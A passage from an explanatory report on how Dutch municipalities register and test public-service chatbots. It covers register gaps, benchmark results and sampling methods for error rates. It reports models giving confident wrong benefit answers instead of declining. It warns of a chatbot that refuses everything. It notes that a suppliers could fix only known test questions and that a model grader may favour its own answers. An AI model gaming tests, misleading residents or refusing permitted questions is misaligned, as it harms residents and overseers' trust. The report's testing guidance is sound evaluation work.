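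Many organisations do not, according to a study of 37 entries from ten central government organisations by the Auditdienst Rijk, the government's internal audit service. Digitale Overheid, a government website, published the study in October 2026 with the audit service's evaluation of the Algorithm Framework, the government's guide to the requirements for using algorithms responsibly. Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) summarises both.

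Organisations almost always completed the administrative fields properly, but they left the impact assessment field empty in two thirds of the register entries. They may have made assessments without recording them, but residents then have no listed document to request. In the field for weighing pros and cons, organisations listed almost only advantages. Outsiders could not understand a third of the entries at all.

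The study of the framework covered eight organisations, including the tax authority and the employee insurance agency UWV. Six were barely familiar with the framework beforehand. Staff who develop and manage algorithms found it too complex, and it focuses more on AI than on other software, such as automated selection for checks. Only three organisations could largely show that their algorithm complied with the GDPR. The GDPR requires organisations to be able to demonstrate compliance, so the missing evidence is a problem even if the other five used personal data lawfully. Only two of the algorithms had measurable indicators that matched their purpose. Without such indicators, an organisation may not know whether its software works, even if it has completed every form.

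The studies cover a few national organisations, so their percentages may not apply to municipalities, but there is evidence of similar problems locally. In Utrecht, staff did not always follow the city's rules on algorithms, and departments mostly failed to check whether their measures against risks worked (Rekenkamer Utrecht's *Publiekssamenvatting rekenkamerrapport ‘Verantwoord omgaan met algoritmes’* (2025)). The auditors welcomed the city's public list but found it too general. They also found that the city council received too little information to judge whether the city used algorithms properly.

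The audit service proposed a decision tree to show organisations which requirements apply to their type of algorithm and its stage of development. This would help a small municipality with one chatbot more than another long guide would. One of the organisations in the register study already records who is responsible for each algorithm. This takes more work but addresses the problem the Rotterdam auditors found in 2021.

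### Why bought software is the biggest gap

Five of the ten organisations in the register study had no process for registering algorithms they had bought, and two called this a blind spot. It was not always clear whether the developer or the user should register an algorithm, so each can assume the other will do it.

The problem matters most to municipalities because they often buy software instead of building it. A town the size of Doesburg is unlikely to train its own language model. It may buy a chatbot from a company that uses another company's model. The supplier of an existing case management system may also add an AI summary function in an update. The town has bought nothing new, so nobody may think to assess or register the function.

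The 2022 audit found that the national identity data office had left both the development and management of its passport photo algorithm to a supplier, under a contract with no clear agreements about the algorithm. The office did not know which variables the software used and could not check whether it still worked properly. It would not have known if the software had rejected photos of people of one nationality more often than photos of others.

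The agency that collects traffic fines passed the audit although it relies on the vehicle authority for its data. It had a written agreement on service quality and regularly monitored performance and disruptions. A municipality could agree similar terms with its chatbot supplier, including notice before the model changes, access to the conversations and the source passages used for each answer, and permission to run and publish its own tests. These terms are much easier to get before signing the contract. Municipalities that buy the same product could negotiate together, since one alone may be too small a customer to get terms that the supplier dislikes.

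Central government also has trouble keeping track of what it buys. Ministries reported 1,588 cloud services to the Court of Audit but did not know the cloud type of 26 per cent of them (Algemene Rekenkamer, *Het Rijk in de cloud*, 2025). Nobody had made the required risk assessment for two thirds of the most important services. Small towns are unlikely to manage this without help if ministries struggle with it.

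### What a chatbot's entry should contain

Entries in the Algorithm Register include the algorithm's category, any impact assessments, and whether it is in use. A resident deciding whether to trust a chatbot needs more specific information. The examples below are for an invented municipality.

| Subject | Too vague | Useful |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "Improves our service" | "Answers general questions. It cannot decide whether you qualify for a benefit." |
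| Technology | "Uses AI" | The supplier, the language model and its version, and the date of the last change |
| Sources | "Municipal information" | A list of the documents, with the date on which an official last checked each one |
| Errors | "Answers may contain errors" | "In June, 9 of 200 test answers about benefits were wrong. Most left out an exception." |
| Impact assessment | An empty field | A link to the assessment and a summary of the risks it covers |
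| Conversations | "We respect your privacy" | How long the municipality keeps them, who can read them and how to request a copy |
| Help | A general email address | A phone number for reaching an employee and a way to report a wrong answer |

The municipality should be responsible for the register entry even if it bought the chatbot, because it chooses the purpose and the sources. The supplier could write the technical description once for all its customers. If 40 municipalities use the same chatbot and the supplier replaces the language model, the supplier can then update the shared description, and each municipality only has to add its new test results. Otherwise, an official in each municipality would have to learn about the change and update the description separately.

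Few people will search a national register before asking the chatbot whether they can accept a gift from a relative. The chatbot should therefore link to its own entry, and the warning about benefits should also appear beside the text box. The full entry will be more useful to journalists and councillors, who can compare the June test with the next one and ask about any rise in wrong answers.

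## How can a municipality test a benefits chatbot?

An error count in a register, such as 9 wrong answers out of 200, is useful only if the municipality asked the kinds of questions residents ask and had someone competent grade the answers. Researchers in Britain, Iceland and Amsterdam have measured answer quality in different ways. None tested social assistance advice in a Dutch or Nordic municipality, but their results help municipalities decide what such a test should include.

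### High averages and some very bad answers

*The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde et al., 2026), published in February by the Open Data Institute in London, tested 11 language models on questions about British public services. A language model wrote questions and reference answers from 2,781 pages of the government website gov.uk, for invented people of different ages, incomes and levels of education. The researchers modelled the style on posts in online forums. This produced 22,066 pairs of questions and answers. The researchers put 7,355 of the questions to seven models and 500 to each of four ChatGPT models.

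Another language model split each answer into separate claims and compared them with the reference answer. The score combines the share of the answer's claims that the reference supports with the share of the reference's facts that the answer covers. A perfect answer scores 1. The table gives the results for six of the models.

| Model | Mean score | Median score | Declined to answer | Extra claims per answer |
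|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.4% | 16.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.2% | 6.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.0% | 6.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.8% | 5.4 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.2% | 14.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 1.4% | 5.7 |

The means are lower than the medians because most answers were good and a minority were very poor. A model would get roughly ChatGPT 5.2's mean if 85 of every 100 answers scored 0.95 and the other 15 scored zero. In one poor answer cited by the Open Data Institute, Qwen3 32B told a pregnant woman that she could get a maternity grant in Scotland, where it is not available. In another, GPT-OSS 20B wrongly stated that people raising an orphaned child could not get Guardian's Allowance if they received other benefits for the child.

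Every question had an answer on gov.uk, so there was little reason for the models to decline. But they also gave wrong answers instead of declining, and residents would have had no warning that those answers were wrong.

The models answered without looking anything up on gov.uk, whereas most municipal chatbots use retrieval. Stronger models have also come out since. The audit is therefore better evidence that a good average can hide bad answers than of a chatbot's error rate today.

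### Answering more questions or answering reliably

The Icelandic website Evrópuvefur answers questions about the EU. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of the site's AI system, tested before the site's relaunch ahead of a referendum on accession talks. One version retrieved information from about 670 articles that experts had written between 2011 and 2013, and the other searched the open web. Both used Google's Gemini models and answered the same 287 generated questions. Between May and July 2026, five social science students with a background in European affairs reviewed 449 of the answers.

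| Result | Curated articles | Open web |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the question | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| Accurate, if it answered the question | 89% | 85% |
| Publishable with minor edits, if it answered the question | 87% | 72% |
| Reviewer objected to at least one source | 6% | 35% |

The difference in accuracy could be due to chance. The figures in the last row are not directly comparable, because reviewers could object to the curated articles only for being out of date, and to web pages only for being untrustworthy or irrelevant.

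On these figures, the curated version would answer about 43 of every 100 questions accurately and 5 inaccurately, and leave 52 unanswered. The web version would answer about 78 accurately and 14 inaccurately, and leave 8 unanswered. The web version would help about 35 more people and misinform 8 or 9 more. If one inaccurate answer does more harm than four accurate ones do good, the curated version is the better choice.

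That is probably the case for questions about whether to report income, since a wrong answer can leave someone in debt. The web version would be better for questions about where to collect a parking permit. The choice also depends on the phone line, because a chatbot that declines to answer does little harm if people can reach an official by phone.

Telling a model to prioritise good sources does not remove the trade-off. The Icelandic researchers gave the web version a list of trusted sites, but the share of citations to those sites rose only from 12 to 21 per cent. Adding to the curated documents is more promising, because when the curated version failed to answer, its response was usually that its articles lacked the information.

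The British government's chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, retrieves text from a much larger collection. In two pilots, more than 10,000 people asked it 26,000 questions. According to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), accuracy has risen from 76 to 90 per cent since the earliest benchmark, and the chatbot now answers 88 per cent of the questions within its scope. Its developers had it ask for clarification when a question was ambiguous, which can help it answer more questions without guessing more. Many of the answers they rated inaccurate answered only part of the question. The published figures do not separate these from errors that could cause someone to lose a benefit.

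An answer can also match its source and still be incomplete. Tax Adviser points out that GOV.UK Chat uses general guidance and not the tax authority's manuals, so its answers may not fully reflect the tax rules.

Some models are much better than others at recognising questions they should not simply answer. *From Values to Benchmarks* (Samson, Gornishka et al., 2026) compared more than 30 models for the city of Amsterdam. It used 530 Dutch prompts with problems such as a false premise or missing information. Language models generated the prompts, and people checked and corrected them. GPT-5 had the best score for factual knowledge but acknowledged the problem in only 14 per cent of the prompts, compared with 43 per cent for the older GPT-4o. The researchers had switched off or minimised the models' extended reasoning, so GPT-5 may do better in normal use. They recommend using their scores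 to draw up a shortlist and then testing those models on the actual task.

### Why complaints miss most errors

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Public Service Chatbot Design and Civic Impact*, studied the chatbot of Atlanta's 311 service, through which residents report problems such as potholes. The chatbot matches keywords and does not use a language model. The researchers analysed 144 comments that users left between January 2023 and April 2024. They also interviewed 16 people, most of them residents, and watched them use the chatbot. People complained of vague or outdated answers where the chatbot should have displayed a message that it had no answer. Some wanted to switch to an employee within the chat.

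The comments gave little idea of how common one fault was. The chatbot asked "In which city?", and people typed "Atlanta" without realising that "city" meant the municipality, not the wider metropolitan area. Problems entering a location stopped 10 of the 16 interviewees from filing a report, but only 8 of the 144 comments described them. The chatbot handled roughly 800 to 1,100 reports a month, so the city received about one comment for every 100 reports.

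Those users at least knew something had gone wrong. Suppose a benefits chatbot gives 500 seriously wrong answers in 50,000 conversations. If one in ten of the people affected discovers the mistake, and one in five of those complains, the municipality receives ten complaints. It may believe serious errors occur once in 5,000 conversations, when the real figure is once in 100. People who write Dutch well and know their rights are also more likely to complain, so complaints are a skewed sample, as past fraud investigations were.

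Satisfaction surveys can miss errors, because someone who believes a wrong answer may be very pleased with it. In the GOV.UK app, 73 per cent of the people surveyed found the chatbot useful, but the analysis covered only 45 responses, so the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way. The Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) describes how the developers also had experts check a sample of answers from the start.

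The Dutch consumer association Consumentenbond polled more than 10,000 people about company chatbots, and seven in ten of those who had used one got no answer to their question (Hart van Nederland's *Consumenten klaar met chatbots* (2026)). The survey measures only the failures that people notice, so this figure would not include people who got a convincing wrong answer.

### Writing the test

The test should start with real questions from residents. Before launch, a municipality can take these from phone notes, emails and counter visits, after removing personal details. After launch, it can add questions from the chat logs. Counter visits matter because people who struggle with forms may avoid the website. Generated questions, such as those in the British and Icelandic studies, are easy to produce and can cover many topics, but they may leave out the muddled questions that are hardest for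 a chatbot to answer.

Benefits officials should write the reference answers from the law and local policy. If they copy from the chatbot's own documents, the test will not detect when one of those documents is out of date. For each question, they should list the facts the answer must contain, the statements that would make it wrong, and any questions the chatbot should ask first. In the British audit, Qwen3 told a small charity to follow the standard tax deadline without asking about its legal form, which affects the deadline. Similarly, a benefits chatbot should ask whether the user has a partner before it gives an income limit. A second official should check and date each reference answer so that someone can update it when the rules change.

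Officials should withhold some of the test questions from the supplier. Otherwise, the supplier could correct the answers to those questions without improving the rest. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) rules out such fixes because improvements have to work across hundreds of thousands of pages.

Each question then needs several versions with the same facts. One might be in correct Dutch, another short and full of spelling mistakes, and others in the languages that many residents speak. Native speakers should write these, because machine translations are often tidier than what people type. For a phone agent, testers with different accents should ask the questions aloud. People with limited literacy should also use the chatbot and explain afterwards what they think they have to do, because even a correct answer can mislead them if the important sentence is hard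 to find among a dozen others.

### Grading errors by their consequences

Officials should grade each error by what would happen to a resident who believed the answer, because an average score weights a missing web link and a wrong refusal too similarly.

| Grade | Example | Likely consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | The chatbot tells someone who may qualify not to apply, or tells a recipient not to report income | Lost benefit, a debt or a fine |
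| Moderate | It names the wrong form or omits a required document | Delay or a wasted visit |
| Minor | It adds irrelevant information to a correct answer | Extra reading |

On this scale, the wrong answer about Guardian's Allowance is severe because it could stop someone from applying. The one about the Scottish maternity grant is moderate if the woman only wastes time on an application, but severe if she spends money expecting the grant to cover it.

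Two officials should independently grade at least some of the answers. In Iceland, reviewers agreed well on whether an answer stayed within its proper scope (0.83, where 1 is full agreement) but poorly on whether it was publishable (0.29). Few answers had more than one reviewer, so these figures are rough. Officials will probably agree more often on whether an answer could cause someone to lose money than on whether it is good.

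### Testing refusal and handover

GOV.UK Chat does not attempt to give advice, according to the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026). A municipality that sets a similar limit has to test both whether the chatbot passes on the questions it should and whether it answers the rest. Officials could, for example, prepare 100 questions of each kind. A chatbot that refuses everything would handle the first 100 perfectly and be useless for the others, so officials should report both results. The questions to pass on should include some in which the resident mentions a debt or a death only in passing.

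To test handover from the chatbot to an employee, a tester has to follow it through to the end. She can ask for an employee at ten in the morning and again at eight in the evening, and record whether anyone responds, how long it takes and whether the employee can read the conversation. In the GOV.UK pilots, some people wanted an adviser who could see their personal information, but the chatbot could not connect them to one. In the Dutch consumer survey, people whom a company chatbot had failed to help often found it difficult or impossible to reach an employee.

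### How many answers to check

If officials grade 300 randomly chosen answers and find no severe errors, the real rate could still be about 1 per cent. At that rate, each answer has a 99 per cent chance of containing no severe error, so the chance of finding none in 300 is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The officials can therefore rule out rates above 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but not lower rates. In 50,000 conversations with one answer each, a 1 per cent rate would mean about 500 answers with severe errors.

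If officials find no severe errors in the answers they check, the one-sided 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the severe error rate is about 3 divided by the number of answers. To rule out a rate above 0.1 per cent at that confidence level, they would have to check about 3,000 answers without finding a severe error. If they check 300 answers, the limit is about 1 per cent when they find no severe errors and about 1.6 per cent when they find one.

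The calculation applies only to a random sample of real conversations. Prepared questions are useful for comparing two versions of a chatbot, but they may be harder or easier than what residents ask. Asking 30 questions ten times each is not equivalent to sampling 300 conversations, because the chatbot may answer those 30 questions well and fail on others.

Officials can check a larger share of conversations on risky topics if they then weight each group's error rate by its share of all conversations. Suppose 10 per cent of conversations concern benefits. Officials check 300 of these and find 12 errors, a rate of 4 per cent. They also check 300 of the other conversations and find 3 errors, a rate of 1 per cent. The overall rate is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3 per cent. Dividing the 15 errors by the 600 conversations checked would give 2.5 per cent, which is too high because half of the checked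 conversations concern benefits.

Comparing language groups takes more answers. Suppose the chatbot makes errors of any grade in 10 per cent of its answers in Turkish and 5 per cent in Dutch. The number of answers needed from each group is roughly:

7.85 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.95) ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430

The factor 7.85 comes from two conventional choices, a significance level of 5 per cent and a power of 80 per cent. The test will therefore report a difference in one of every 20 cases where none exists, and will detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. If officials check only 100 answers from each group, they will miss the difference almost three times out of four. Detecting a difference between 7 and 5 per cent would take about 2,200 answers from each group.

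A town the size of Doesburg may not have 430 conversations in Turkish in a year. It could ask the chatbot prepared questions in both languages, or combine its results with those of other municipalities that use the same system. If a small test finds no significant difference, the town should not take that as evidence that the chatbot serves both groups equally well.

### Testing again after every change

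The municipality should repeat the test whenever someone changes the model, its instructions or the source documents. In the Icelandic study, the web version never cited the public broadcaster, RÚV. When the researchers asked the same questions again for another experiment, it cited RÚV 50 times. The model and search tool were the same and the instructions almost identical, but the researchers had changed the format for listing sources, and the two experiments were several days apart.

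Changes meant to improve answers can make them worse. When researchers in the British audit showed the models three examples of good answers, six models made fewer claims per answer, and five of those six scored lower. The drops were small, from less than 0.01 to 0.05, but a municipality that only checked whether the answers had become shorter would have missed them.

The total number of errors can also stay the same when individual answers change. An old and a new version might each answer 15 of 300 questions wrongly, with only five of those questions in common. The new version would then have corrected ten answers and broken ten others. Officials should compare the versions question by question, and look first at severe errors that the old version did not make. GOV.UK Chat's developers compare versions with *GOV.UK Chat Evaluation*, which stores questions with their expected answers and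 generates new answers for comparison.

### A language model as grader

Grading 430 answers in each of two languages takes about 72 hours at five minutes per answer. A language model can grade them much faster, and British and Dutch researchers use models this way. Samson and colleagues used a panel of three models that they had checked against human judgements.

High agreement with people can mislead when errors are rare. If 2 per cent of answers contain a severe error, a grader that approves everything will agree with the officials 98 per cent of the time. The municipality needs to know what share of the severe errors the grader finds. It can measure this by having officials and the grader assess the same set of answers, including many with known errors.

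The British scores may be too high for a related reason. Claude 4.5 Haiku made almost 17 more claims per answer than the reference answers contained, yet its mean score was 0.87. If a reference answer contains 10 facts and the model makes 27 claims, the grader must accept about 21 of them to give that score. Some of those claims may repeat or split the same facts, but the grader, a small Llama model, may also have accepted claims it should have rejected. The researchers found that its judgements differed little from people's, but they checked only 100 outputs from across the whole procedure. The grader was also one of the 11 models they tested, and they warn that it may have favoured its own answers.

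A language model can sort the chatbot's answers, but officials should read every answer it marks as a possible severe error and a random sample of those it approves. The sorting model should come from a different supplier than the chatbot's model to make shared mistakes less likely, though they can still occur. The sorting model cannot correct an outdated reference answer.

### When to switch the chatbot off

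No chatbot could meet the standard of certainty that ended Amsterdam's Smart Check pilot, so a municipality needs a numerical limit instead. The responsible politician should set it before the first results arrive, because people may be tempted to change it once they see them.

Suppose a municipality sets a limit of three severe errors in a random sample of 300 conversations. A chatbot that makes severe errors in 2 per cent of all conversations will reach the limit 94 per cent of the time. A chatbot with a rate of 0.5 per cent, which the municipality has decided it can accept, will still reach the limit 19 per cent of the time. If the municipality draws a new sample every month, this second chatbot has a 92 per cent chance of reaching the limit at least once a year. The municipality could therefore stop the chatbot from answering benefit questions as soon as it reaches the limit, check another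 300 conversations from before the stop, and use all 600 to decide whether to resume.

Officials should act on even a single severe error. If the chatbot gives the wrong income limit, for example, they can block that topic the same day and search the logs for other residents who got the same answer.

The contract with the supplier has to allow for this testing. If two officials each review 300 answers at five minutes per answer, they need 50 hours in total, so two days' notice of a new model is too short. The contract could require ten working days' notice and a test copy that matches the live system, and let the municipality keep the old version until the officials have finished. It also needs to let them send hundreds of questions automatically without paying for each test.

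The supplier should deliver the chat logs in a searchable format, with the records needed to reconstruct an answer, and hand over the remaining logs when the contract ends. The municipality should be able to block a topic or switch off the chatbot without asking the supplier or paying a penalty.

The Open Data Institute advises governments against long contracts that tie them to one model, because the best model keeps changing. GOV.UK Chat's developers built it so that they can replace the model without replacing the rest of the system. A municipality can ask for the same, as long as the supplier cannot switch to a new model until it has passed the test.
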